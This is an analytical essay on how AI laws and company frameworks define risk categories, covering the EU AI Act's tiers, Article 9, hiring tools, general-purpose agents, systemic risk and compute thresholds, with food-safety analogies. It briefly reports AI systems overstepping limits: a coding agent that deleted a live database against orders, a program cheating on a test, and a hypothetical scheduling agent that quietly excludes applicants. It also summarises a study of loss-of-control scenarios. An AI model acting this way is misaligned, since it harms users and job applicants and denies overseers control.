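# Risk categories in AI law and company safety frameworks: the harms they assume can be managed, and the harms they omit

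## What a legal risk category assumes about harm

A risk category is a class of AI systems, models or harms to which a law or an AI company's safety policy attaches particular duties. Under the EU AI Act, software that ranks job applicants counts as "high-risk", and its provider must meet a list of requirements before selling it. SB 53, California's law on the most capable models, defines "catastrophic risk" as the risk that a single incident of a listed kind causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Large AI developers also define their own categories in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous abilities a company tests its models for and what it does when it finds them.

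*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts over 1,200 AI bills that US state lawmakers introduced in 2025, nearly double the number from the year before. Almost 150 became law. The bills cover subjects as different as deepfakes, biased decision software and rogue AI systems, but the press calls them all "AI legislation".

Anyone who drafts a risk category must assume that certain people get hurt, that a certain chain of causes leads to the harm, and that someone could intervene somewhere in that chain. These assumptions are the category's theory of harm. Drafters seldom state the theory, but it largely determines which harms a regulator looks for and which it never considers.

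### Hazard, harm and risk

Food law has the cleanest vocabulary for this. A hazard is something with the potential to hurt. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) gives the example, in its explainer *Hazard vs. Risk*, of a shark in the sea; swimming with the shark is a risk. Harm is the bite. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002), which lays down the general principles of EU food law, makes risk depend on two things: how likely a hazard is to damage someone's health, and how serious the damage would be. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them:

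risk = probability of the event × size of the loss

Suppose a machine has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that costs $1 million. Its risk is $1,000 a year, the same as that of a machine with a 1 in 10 chance each year of a $10,000 accident. An insurer can charge both owners the same premium, and a regulator with few inspectors can send them first to a machine with a risk of $50,000 a year.

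For machines, the probability comes from records of earlier accidents. There are no such records for an accident that would happen in a way nobody has yet seen. Suppose such an accident would kill 1,000 people, and one expert puts its yearly chance at 1 in 100 while another puts it at 1 in 10 million. The expected toll is then either ten deaths a year or one death every 10,000 years, so multiplying the probability by the number of deaths does not resolve the experts' disagreement.

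The legal scholar Margot Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), traces this difficulty to two economists. Frank Knight, in 1921, separated measurable risk from "unmeasurable uncertainty". John Maynard Keynes, in 1937, wrote of matters with "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". Kaminski also gives a reason to expect the difficulty with AI in particular. Complex systems tend to produce many tiny failures and a few enormous ones, so the average of past incidents is a poor guide to the worst one to come. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) similarly concedes that forecasts of marginal risk, the danger a technology adds to existing risks, will always be speculative to some degree.

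### The choice to treat harms as risks

Risk-based regulation tries to prevent or reduce harm in advance, across a whole population, and usually imposes the heaviest duties where the risks are largest. Kaminski sorts its tools into three groups. Precautionary tools keep a product off the market until somebody shows it is safe enough, as with licensing for new medicines. Assessment and mitigation tools require the developer to study the risks and reduce them. Post-market tools, such as monitoring and recalls, apply once people are using the product. AI law relies heavily on assessment and mitigation.

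There are good reasons to regulate AI this way, and Kaminski has argued for several of them in earlier work. The main alternative is to let injured people sue. But someone rejected by a hiring program may never find out why, the programmer may not have foreseen the result, and when a small loss is spread over thousands of people, no one person has much reason to hire a lawyer. A duty to test in advance applies without anyone first having to prove what caused a harm.

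Kaminski argues that calling a harm a "risk" commits a lawmaker to assuming that the technology will be used, because people take risks for the sake of some benefit, whereas they avoid dangers. The regulator's job is then to fix the technology. Kaminski calls this approach "techno-correctionist", a term borrowed from the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin. It leaves little room to conclude that nobody should build a particular system at all.

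Risk analysis also weighs total harm against total benefit, so it can overlook a grave injury to a few people if the benefit to everyone else is large. It has tended to take an average adult as its standard person. Harms that can be quantified also draw attention away from those that can't. Kaminski cites an extreme case in which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to consider terrorist attacks, saying it could not quantify them. A number may also conceal a value judgment, such as how much unfairness is acceptable, that a technical body made without public debate. People whom the rules fail to protect often get no compensation. This affects regulation too, because lawsuits are one way regulators learn that a rule has stopped working.

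This argument has two limits. Kaminski was writing in 2023 about drafts, bills and a handful of existing laws, and relied on experience with chemicals, food and reactors, so the article's claims about how risk regulation will affect AI law are predictions. The texts Kaminski reviewed also fit poorly with a simple version of the argument. Nearly all of them aimed to protect people against bias and discrimination, and several covered other fundamental rights, so lawmakers can evidently name harms readily even when those harms are hard to measure.

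The problem arises later, when a company has to show that it has complied. The draft EU AI Act called for testing against "preliminarily defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", and Kaminski asks how anyone would do that for dignity or autonomy. A law can therefore name a harm that goes unaddressed in practice because developers have no figure to report for it. There is no obvious way around this. *Against AI Half Measures* (2025) argues that legal standards and enforceable risk thresholds are what give organisations a real incentive to act accountably. If so, the rules with the most force will often be the ones that require numbers.

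### Three senses of "tractable"

When lawmakers or companies treat a harm as manageable, they may mean that somebody can foresee it and trace it to a responsible party, that available tests can measure it, or that a duty the law can impose would reduce it. A harm that meets all three conditions is fully tractable, but many harms meet only one or two.

A company that publishes a customer's medical history can foresee the customer's distress and clearly causes it, but that distress is hard to measure. Kaminski points out that cases of identity theft are easy to count, but injuries to dignity or autonomy are not.

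Liver cancer from mould toxins in food is the reverse case. Toxicologists can estimate, within a range, how many cases the toxins cause each year, but no patient can trace a tumour to a particular jar of peanut butter.

The law can do little about some harms even when somebody can attribute and measure them. Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model (the numbers that make up the trained system) and tests later show that it gives useful help to computer criminals. Everyone knows who released the model, and the tests measured how capable it is, but an order to withdraw it would not retrieve the copies that strangers have already downloaded. A legal duty that applied before release could have reduced the harm, so whether a harm is reducible depends on when a duty begins as well as on what it requires.

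### Five questions, and a limit on toxins in peanuts

Five questions bring out the theory of harm behind any rule of this kind:

1. Who is harmed?
2. By what path does the harm reach them?
3. What unit does the rule regulate: a use, a model, a company?
4. What triggers the duty?
5. What evidence satisfies it?

*A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* similarly compares frameworks by what they protect, whom they make responsible, which methods they prescribe and where in the system they intervene. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, observe that policymakers developed many of their tools for AI built to do one task, so those tools encode assumptions about what an AI system is. A rule that depends on a system's purpose is easier to apply to a program that reads X-rays than to a model that will attempt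 almost any task.

The EU's limit on aflatoxins is a case where all the questions have firm answers. Aflatoxins are poisons that certain moulds produce, mostly in hot and humid climates, on crops such as peanuts, maize and figs. They harm consumers who buy and eat food from mouldy crops. The liver turns the toxin into a compound that damages DNA, and a small number of consumers develop liver cancer.

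The remaining answers come from the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/915* (2023). The unit it regulates is the food as a business places it on the market, not the farm, the company or the consumer's whole diet. Selling the food or using it as an ingredient triggers the duty. The evidence is a laboratory result. Peanuts ready for the consumer may contain at most 2.0 micrograms per kilogram of aflatoxin B1, the most common aflatoxin and among the most potent, and at most 4.0 micrograms per kilogram of the four main aflatoxins combined.

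The rule applies even if nobody has fallen ill, and nobody has to prove what caused an illness. Because no one can trace the harm to a seller, the Commission tied the duty to a proxy, the level of contamination, which an inspector can trace to one consignment. AI regulators also try to use proxies for harm, and how well this works depends on how closely the proxy tracks the harm.

For aflatoxin it follows rather closely, and EFSA has published the calculation. In 2017 the international body that sets food standards was considering a limit of 10 micrograms per kilogram for ready-to-eat peanuts, against the EU's 4, and the European Commission asked how the change would affect public health. Knutsen, Alexander and colleagues (2018), in *Effect on public health of a possible increase of the maximum level*, started from how much toxin the average peanut eater takes in. Their highest estimate under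 the existing limit was 2.74 nanograms a day per kilogram of body weight.

They multiplied this intake by the toxin's potency, the number of extra cancers a year per 100,000 people for each nanogram. On cautious assumptions, the potency is 0.049 for most people and 0.562 for carriers of hepatitis B. If 5.61% of the population are carriers, the weighted average is about 0.078. Multiplying that by an intake of 2.74 nanograms gives 0.213 cancers a year per 100,000 people. With the limit at 10 micrograms, intake would rise to 4.28 nanograms and the cancer rate would rise to 0.333. On the most favourable assumptions, the rate rounds to 0.001 in both scenarios.

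Even here, the risk estimate spans a factor of about 200. The comparison between the two limits is much more certain, with the higher limit carrying 1.6 to 1.8 times the risk of the lower. Each limit also involves the averaging that Kaminski describes. On those cautious figures, a hepatitis B carrier faces more than eleven times the risk that a non-carrier does from the same handful of peanuts, yet a single limit covers both.

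The 4 micrograms are not a known safe level for peanuts. Aflatoxins damage DNA, so no intake can be identified as free of risk, according to Knutsen and colleagues. EFSA's overview *Aflatoxins in food* describes EU policy as keeping levels as low as reasonably achievable under good farming, storage and processing. Much therefore depends on how far producers can reduce contamination, which is tractability in the sense of reducibility.

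Other limits for the same toxins vary with the product and its intended use. Dried figs may contain 10 micrograms in total. Peanuts that a business will still sort or treat before sale may contain 15. Peanuts for crushing into refined oil have no limit, provided the label states that purpose and the consignment is going to a crushing plant. The limits apply unless the label makes clear that the nuts are not for food. Similarly, the EU AI Act's four tiers depend largely on the purpose a provider declares for a system.

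### Other reasons why a line falls where it does

Lawmakers may regulate the harms they can manage and leave out the rest because they cannot manage them, but there are at least four other possible explanations.

Lobbying is the most familiar way companies influence risk categories. A company may want a narrow category because a wide one would cost it money. Kaminski is also concerned that, after a law is enacted, companies may define the harm in ways that suit them if the law leaves terms such as "fairness" for them to fill in.

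A body's legal competence is what it has the power to do. A city council can bind employers in its city but has no power over how a laboratory elsewhere trains a model. Courts face limits too. Kaminski cites *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), in which the US Supreme Court held that a mere risk of future harm was not enough of an injury to give a person standing to sue.

Copying from existing law explains much of what Kaminski found. The draft EU AI Act borrowed from product safety rules and from a British method of sending inspectors where the risks are greatest. A bill in Washington State drew on environmental impact statements, and the voluntary framework of the US standards agency NIST grew out of its earlier work on cybersecurity. Lawyers reuse the rules they know, and those rules keep the assumptions about harm that suited their original subjects.

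Finally, public attention determines which issues a legislature considers in the year it acts. Kaminski writes that any version of risk regulation is shaped partly by "galvanizing policy moments" and by the parties in power at the time.

Each explanation for an omission would leave somewhat different evidence. If a harm was left out because it was intractable, nobody should have been able to test for it or assign it at the time, and similar harms with good tests should be in the law. A category that appears in an early draft and disappears after companies object suggests lobbying, though it does not prove it. Borrowed wording and requirements that fit the old subject better than the new one are signs of copying. An omission that matches the limits of a legislature's powers points to competence as the explanation, and the timing of an omission points to attention.

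Often the evidence will not clearly show whether a risk category omits a harm because nobody can measure it or because an industry wanted it left out. The industry has a strong incentive to argue that the harm can't be measured, and sometimes it will be correct.

### Loss of control and emergent agency

Loss of control, a harm that recurs in recent AI rules, is a difficult case for all of this vocabulary. It is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Lawmakers and experts roughly agree on that definition but differ on the rest. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report, a review by a large international group of experts, also requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". A program that cheats on a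 test against its user's wishes might meet the EU wording, read literally, but it falls far short of the report's.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, propose three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. Their examples include a coding system that wiped a company's live database after its user had told it to change nothing.
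- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, as with human extinction.

Only the bounded and strict degrees count as loss of control proper in this scheme. A threshold of about $1.4 billion in economic damage separates deviation from the bounded degree. A 2011 US government assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion, and Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation to set their threshold.

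To see what experts mean by the term, they reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions. They kept the 12 whose economic cost they could estimate. Eight fell in the bounded range and four ended in extinction. None fell below the $1.4 billion threshold, which is a large part of why they place deviation outside the concept.

The degrees help distinguish a deleted database from a disaster, but the method excludes harms that can't be measured. It dropped 28 of the 40 scenarios because they were too vague to measure, and it left out the slow disempowerment of humanity from the start because its nature was uncertain.

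The scheme is also meant to rate severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) separately from persistence (how hard the process is to interrupt). In practice, Stix and colleagues used a single cost estimate for both. An AI system that nobody could shut down but that had so far done no damage would therefore count as a deviation at most, although it fits the ordinary meaning of "loss of control" better than many expensive accidents do. They acknowledge part of this problem, noting that control can be lost gradually, before any damage appears, and that some small deviations may be early warnings of something worse.

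Emergent agency is goal-directed behaviour that nobody designed. It arises from training or from the interaction of many AI agents. It can occur without loss of control, since people may still be able to stop a system that has acquired its own goals.

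## The EU AI Act's four tiers: harm as a property of a product's use

The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, and lawyers usually describe it as having four tiers. The Act bans some practices and allows "high-risk" systems on strict conditions. It requires companies to be open about certain other systems, such as chatbots, and leaves the rest almost unregulated. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, including those with "systemic risk".

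Article 3(2) of the current AI Act defines risk much as EU food law does, by how probable a harm is and how severe it would be (Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, sets out the text with the changes marked). But legislators sorted practices and uses into tiers in advance, so a company finds its tier by looking up what its product is for, not by estimating probability or severity.

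### What falls in each tier

Article 5 contains the bans. The original list had eight entries:

- manipulating people into significant harm
- exploiting weaknesses such as age or disability to the same effect
- "social scoring" that leads to unjustified treatment
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from a profile alone
- scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases
- reading emotions at work or in schools
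- using biometric data to infer traits such as race or sexual orientation
- live facial recognition by police in public places

The Act assumes that no safeguard would be enough for most of the uses it bans, though some bans have exceptions. For instance, police may use live biometric recognition to search for a kidnapping victim.

Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk in two ways (European Commission, *Article 6*). First, it may be a product, or the safety component of a product, covered by one of the safety laws in Annex I, such as those on lifts or medical devices, if that law requires an outside body to check the product. Second, its use may be listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, policing, migration, and the courts and elections. The provider of a high-risk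 system must manage its risks, control the quality of its training data, document how it works, keep logs, and make it accurate, secure and open to human oversight.

Article 50 sets out the transparency duties. People must be able to tell that they are talking to a machine, and companies whose systems generate images, sound, video or text must mark the output as artificial. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a short scholarly introduction to the Act, describes the danger as "impersonation or deceit". The theory is that the harm comes from someone believing something false, and that a label would prevent it.

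The Act sets almost no requirements for all other AI systems, from spam filters to video games. Providers and professional users must take some steps to help their staff understand AI, but do not have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

### The inheritance from product law

Since the 1980s, the EU has regulated many products by setting essential requirements and leaving the manufacturer to show that a product meets them. The manufacturer then applies the CE mark and may sell the product throughout the single market. Inspectors can check the product later and order a recall. The AI Act adopted this whole system, including the CE mark and the idea of an intended purpose.

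Article 3(12) defines intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", as the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents describe it. The concept works well for physical goods. For example, whether a heart-rate sensor is a medical device or a fitness gadget depends on whether its maker sells it to diagnose an illness or to joggers, so the maker knows which it is and can test it accordingly.

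When applied to AI, the concept implies a particular kind of harm. The victim is an identifiable person, such as a patient or job applicant, on whom someone uses the system. The harm comes from a wrong or biased output in a known use, and a known provider could have prevented it. The duties begin when the provider first puts the system on the market or into service, so research and testing before that point mostly fall outside the Act. The evidence of compliance is a file of documents and test results.

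The Act extends the concept slightly by requiring providers of high-risk systems to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well. Under Article 3(13), such misuse can result from human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems.

Copying explains much of this structure, and so do the limits of the EU's legal powers. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights. It based the Act mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets it remove obstacles to trade between member states. A law on products for sale fits that power far better than a general law against unfair automated decisions would. The clearest omission also reflects the limits of the EU's powers. Article 2(3) excludes AI for military, defence or national security purposes because national security remains a matter for the member states,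 even though weapons can hurt people and a buyer can test them.

### Article 9(3) and the risks a provider may ignore

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage the system's risks throughout its life. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks that the intended use poses to health, safety or fundamental rights, and estimate how large they are, allowing for foreseeable misuse. It must add any risks discovered after sale, then take measures against the risks it has identified.

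In the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, paragraph 3 limits the risks in question to those "which may be reasonably mitigated or eliminated" through the way the provider develops or designs the system, or through the technical information supplied with it.

This is the Act's plainest statement about tractability, here meaning that a risk can be reduced. The other senses appear in paragraph 2, which covers risks that a provider can foresee, and paragraph 8, which requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". Kaminski, responding to slightly different wording in the draft, asked how anyone would set such a threshold for dignity.

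Read literally, paragraph 3 has an odd result when several companies sell similar hiring tools that all give low scores to people with gaps in their careers. An applicant with such a gap may find no work anywhere, even though each tool on its own makes only a modest error. A provider may foresee this, but Article 9 does not require it to manage the risk if it cannot prevent the combined effect by redesigning its own tool or adding information to the manual.

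Paragraph 5 might close the gap. It requires measures that bring the overall residual risk, meaning what remains after the provider's work, to a level "judged to be acceptable", but doesn't specify who decides. If the overall residual risk includes risks that nobody can reduce, a provider whose system carries a grave one cannot lawfully sell it. However, paragraph 3 applies to "the risks referred to in this Article", which suggests that such risks are excluded. The courts are unlikely to settle this before the duties begin to apply.

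The limit is defensible because a provider cannot control how an employer treats the people its tool rejects, and requiring it to do so would amount to a ban. The Act gives some duties to "deployers", the organisations that use a system. But the duty to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it falls mainly on public authorities and on companies that assess creditworthiness or price insurance, and an ordinary private employer does not have it. The AI Act may therefore leave nobody responsible for assessing a foreseeable risk in private hiring that the provider cannot remove through design, although data protection law may require an assessment.

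### A CV-screening tool, step by step

Suppose a company sells software that reads CVs, compares them with a job description and with records of earlier hires, and shows the recruiter the top five candidates.

1. **Is it an AI system?** Yes. It infers from its input how to produce recommendations, which is the core of the definition in Article 3(1).
2. **Does Article 5 ban it?** No. A version that judged applicants' emotions from a video interview might fall under the ban on reading emotions at work.
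3. **Is it a product or safety component under Annex I?** No.
4. **Does Annex III list the use?** Yes. Point 4(a) covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people.
5. **Does the exemption in Article 6(3) apply?** No.

Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system from the high-risk tier if it poses no significant risk of harm. The system must also perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already finished, look for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgment, or do preparatory work for an assessment. A system never qualifies if it profiles people, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate them, as a tool that scores applicants does.

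In its draft worked examples, the European Commission classes this kind of ranking tool as high-risk because its scores are a primary input to recruiters' decisions, even though recruiters can override it. McCann FitzGerald also warns employers in *Employment Spotlight* that a "human in the loop" does not by itself change the classification.

Other recruitment software qualifies for the exemption. The Commission's examples include a program that schedules interviews, one that checks an applicant's bar membership against an official register, and one that organises CVs into a database for recruiters to search. The Commission calls the database task "narrow procedural" but cites the condition for preparatory tasks, apparently by mistake.

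The database is a harder case than the Commission's short entry suggests. If the program misreads a foreign degree, the recruiter's search will miss that applicant, who loses the job just as someone the ranking tool put last would. The exemption depends on the function the provider intends, and even a clerical function can have serious effects. The provider must still write down why it considers the system exempt, register the system, and show its reasoning to the authorities if they ask.

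### The same job, given to a general-purpose agent

Now suppose the employer's staff already use a general-purpose agent, a program that can read files, search the web and send email on request. Instead of buying hiring software, a manager tells the agent to read 300 CVs and name the ten best applicants. This puts the applicants in much the same danger as hiring software would.

The agent is an AI system, it isn't banned, and it is not a safety component. Whether Annex III covers it depends on its intended purpose, and here the answer turns on what its provider has written. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) make three situations fairly clear:

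- The provider advertises the agent for all kinds of office work and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. The intended purpose then includes those uses, and the agent is high-risk.
- The terms of service forbid recruitment, but the advertising shows a manager drawing up a shortlist. The agent is still high-risk, because a bare statement in the terms is not enough.
- Every document clearly and consistently excludes recruitment. The agent is not high-risk when the provider sells it.

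If the employer uses the agent for hiring even though the provider has consistently excluded that use, Article 25 may apply. Anyone who modifies a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The employer might then have to document and test a system that it did not build and cannot inspect. A provider that has clearly ruled out conversion to high-risk use need not hand over its documentation and, since the amendments of July 2026, need not cooperate with the new provider either. It is unclear whether a single instruction from a manager "modifies" the intended purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

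The exemption in Article 6(3) fits the agent poorly too. Choosing the ten best applicants involves profiling, so it cannot be exempt. Sorting the same CVs into folders could be exempt as a narrow procedural task, and the agent might do both within a minute. But the Act classifies the system by its stated purposes, so the classification does not change from one instruction to the next.

The guidelines are still a draft. The consultation closed on 23 July 2026. The Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. Even once adopted, the guidelines will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

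Agents also raise a problem that better guidelines would not solve. An employer might use an agent only to schedule interviews, and the agent might start leaving out applicants it rates as weak without being told to. The provider did not intend this, and the employer did not misuse the product. The agent's stated purpose is scheduling, so it is exempt from the high-risk tier. Article 9 would have required the provider to look for unexpected risks, but it applies only to systems already in that tier. An authority could reclassify the agent later, but only after finding out what it was doing.

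Companies had trouble with classification well before agents were common. In 2023 the Munich organisation appliedAI tried to classify 106 AI systems used in businesses under the draft Act. It classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not tell for the remaining 40%. The draft guidelines answer some of the questions behind the 40% figure, which now mainly reflects how companies saw the law before its text was settled.

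### Lists drawn up without measurements

A closed list will always include some harmless systems and miss some harmful ones. According to the Commission's examples, even a program that emails applicants to confirm that their forms have arrived falls within the recruitment category, and it needs the exemption to avoid being classed as high-risk. A chatbot that lonely people treat as a friend falls within none of the eight areas. Unless it manipulates them in a way that Article 5 bans, its provider's main duty under the tiers is to make clear that it is a machine.

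*Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights!* (Grozdanovski and De Cooman, 2023) searches the Commission's preparations for its 2021 proposal for evidence that the listed uses do more harm than others. It compares the public consultations with the text that followed and finds that the Commission disregarded the results on several important points, including whether to regulate AI across the whole economy or sector by sector. It concludes that the fact-finding was a formality to support a policy the Commission had already chosen in a 2020 white paper. Parliament and the national governments then bargained over the lists, adding bans and high-risk uses with little published justification.

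They attribute this to the Act's unusual concept of risk. EU rules on food or chemicals deal with physical injury, and scientists can estimate how the injury rate changes with the dose, so regulators can set limits such as the one on aflatoxin in peanuts. The AI Act also counts violations of fundamental rights as harm, and Grozdanovski and De Cooman argue that these are "not scientifically measurable". They cite the legal scholar Claudia Quelle, who pointed out that nobody can set a maximum privacy impact of 2.5 milligrams per person per year.

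Article 10 of the AI Act, which requires checks on the data used to train a system, is based on principles rather than measurements. The EU's charter of rights guarantees equality and non-discrimination. An expert group advising the Commission turned those rights into an ethical principle of fairness, and then into a recommendation on diversity and non-discrimination. The Commission then made that recommendation a legal duty. For a CV-screening tool, the duty therefore follows from a view about what applicants are owed, and did not first require a count of the applicants such tools had wrongly rejected.

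This could matter in court, because EU measures must be proportionate, and for ordinary risk regulation the EU courts expect a complete and objective assessment of the evidence. Grozdanovski and De Cooman, writing about a draft of the Act, speculate that it would struggle to meet that standard. But the courts seldom overturn a measure unless it is manifestly inappropriate, and they may accept consistency with existing law and values as enough.

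"Not scientifically measurable" is also too strong for some of these harms. The insult of being rejected by a machine because of your sex can't be measured in units, but anyone with the records can compare how often a tool shortlists women and men. A large gap does not prove unlawful discrimination, but it is a good reason to investigate.

Even so, their findings suggest that lawmakers also named harms they could not measure. The Commission put discrimination and other rights violations at the centre of the Act knowing that it had few figures for them. How easily a harm can be measured and reduced had more influence on providers' duties, which require metrics and let providers disregard risks they cannot reasonably reduce. A harm listed on principle can therefore receive little attention in a provider's risk file.

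The best argument for fixed lists is legal certainty. A company that sells hiring software can read Annex III before it spends any money and know roughly which tier its product falls in. If the law instead required a judgment of each system's danger, the company might not learn its product's tier until an authority or a court disagreed with the company's own assessment. The appliedAI study found 40% of cases unclear, which weakens this argument, but a case-by-case test would probably have produced more unclear cases.

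The Commission must review Annex III every year and can add uses to it without a new act of Parliament. Under Article 7, a new use must fall within one of the eight existing areas and pose at least as great a risk as the uses already listed. The Commission could therefore add another kind of hiring software, but it could not use this power to add companion chatbots as a new area or to cover a danger that arises from a model's own behaviour rather than from an intended use.

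### What the Digital Omnibus delayed and what it added

The Act's first large revision, in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, they now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, sixteen months later than planned, and on 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I, a year later than planned. A company selling a CV-ranking tool today therefore has no duty under Article 9. If it lawfully puts that model of the tool on the market before the duties begin, it can generally keep selling it without meeting them, unless its design changes significantly. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

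The regulation also narrowed the Annex I route. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or non-safety quality control no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The transparency duties went ahead on 2 August 2026, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, but generative systems already on the market had four more months to start marking their output.

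At the same time, lawmakers added two bans to Article 5. According to Abreu Advogados's *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2026. One covers "nudification" apps and other AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without their consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material.

The new bans depart from the rest of the Act because they don't depend only on a system's intended purpose. A provider breaks them if the system is intended to make such material, or if it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and the material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can obtain without significant technical changes. A general image generator can therefore be illegal even if its provider never mentions nudity. The safeguards that the regulation suggests include cleaning the training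 data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse.

For organisations that use such a system, the ban still depends on purpose, and they break it only if they set out to produce the forbidden material. Private individuals acting at home are not "deployers", so stopping them is left to criminal law.

This harm is tractable because the person in the picture is identifiable, and usually so is the company whose system made it. An inspector can test whether ordinary requests produce the forbidden output, and test again after the provider improves its filters. Because the harm is this visible, lawmakers could regulate a general-purpose system by what it does. In hiring, where a rejected applicant may never learn that software was involved, they still regulate a system by the provider's stated purpose.

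Tractability does not explain the timing, though. Public attention, or simply the growth of the harm, fits it better. The EU already knew about sexual deepfakes in 2024, when it adopted a directive on violence against women that made spreading them a crime, while the AI Act treated deepfakes mainly as something to label. Regulators could have tested an image generator then in much the same way as now. The recitals to the 2026 regulation, which give its reasons, refer to the "widespread use" of such systems and an "urgent need" for a ban.

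The reasons for the delay are less clear. The recitals attribute it to late technical standards, late national authorities and higher costs than expected. The difficulty of turning fundamental rights into tests may explain part of the delay, but it cannot explain all of it, because lawmakers also postponed the duties for AI in lifts and medical devices, where the feared injuries are physical and engineers have long experience of testing. The recitals also mention consultations in which stakeholders asked for further changes, which is consistent with both successful lobbying and companies being right that they could not comply in time.

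## The EU's four named systemic risks for general-purpose models

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted systems into risk tiers mainly by their purpose. A general-purpose model can translate a contract, write malicious code and rank job applicants, so no single tier fits it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts that lawmakers added separate rules for such models late in the negotiations.

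The added rules apply to the model, the trained component that companies build into their products, while the tiers still apply to the products. An agent that falls outside the high-risk tier because its provider rules out its use in recruitment may therefore contain a model whose provider has separate duties. Under Article 55, the provider of a model with "systemic risk" must test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Providers of other general-purpose models mainly have to document their models and have a copyright policy.

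### A danger specific to the most advanced models

The definition is in paragraph 65 of the European Commission's *Article 3* page. A systemic risk has to meet three conditions:

- It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable damage to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
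- It can spread "at scale across the value chain", which means from the model into the products that other companies build on it.

Paragraph 64 defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" what the most advanced models can do, so whether a model has them depends on what other models can do. Suppose a model released in 2025 could help a novice grow a dangerous virus. If much better models are on sale by 2027, the old one no longer has high-impact capabilities, although it is exactly as useful to the novice as before. Restricting the old model may achieve little once better ones are everywhere, but that is a limit on how much the law can reduce the harm and doesn't make the old model safer.

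The term "systemic risk" comes from banking, where it means the breakdown of a whole system, as when one bank's failure brings down others. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, point out that financial regulators look for this danger in the connections between institutions, and find the AI Act's definition too narrow by comparison. Even models of ordinary capability can create such risks. If hundreds of companies build on one model, its bias reappears in hiring, lending and content moderation at once. If several models were trained on similar data, they may all fail at the same time.

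Hacker and colleagues prefer the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Act places duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and lists the kinds of harm they must look for, including harm to fundamental rights. For many of the harms Hacker and colleagues describe, a model's reach is a better guide than its capability. But reach is harder to measure for a model than for a platform, because most of the people a model affects may be customers of another company.

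### What training compute can stand in for

Regulators need a way to tell which models have high-impact capabilities, and the AI Act gives them a proxy. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. A standard approximation for language models is:

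training compute = 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of words the model learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the 10^25 threshold. Using 20 trillion tokens raises the total to about 1.2 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

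Compute is a useful trigger because a company can calculate it before the model is finished, it requires no agreed test of intelligence or danger, and larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. Like the aflatoxin limit, a compute threshold lets a regulator act before anyone is hurt, but nobody can estimate deaths per computing operation as toxicologists estimate cancers per dose. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed threshold corresponds to greater capability over time.

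Compute does not measure what a model tends to do or how many people depend on it. As Hacker and colleagues note, a threshold based on compute may miss a smaller system embedded in critical infrastructure and catch a huge one that society hardly uses.

The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria in Annex XIII such as benchmark results, autonomy and access to tools. A copy of the annex on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya also lists reach, which the law presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. The provider of a model above the threshold can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing, from the model's capabilities, that it poses no such risk. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes how providers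 can do this.

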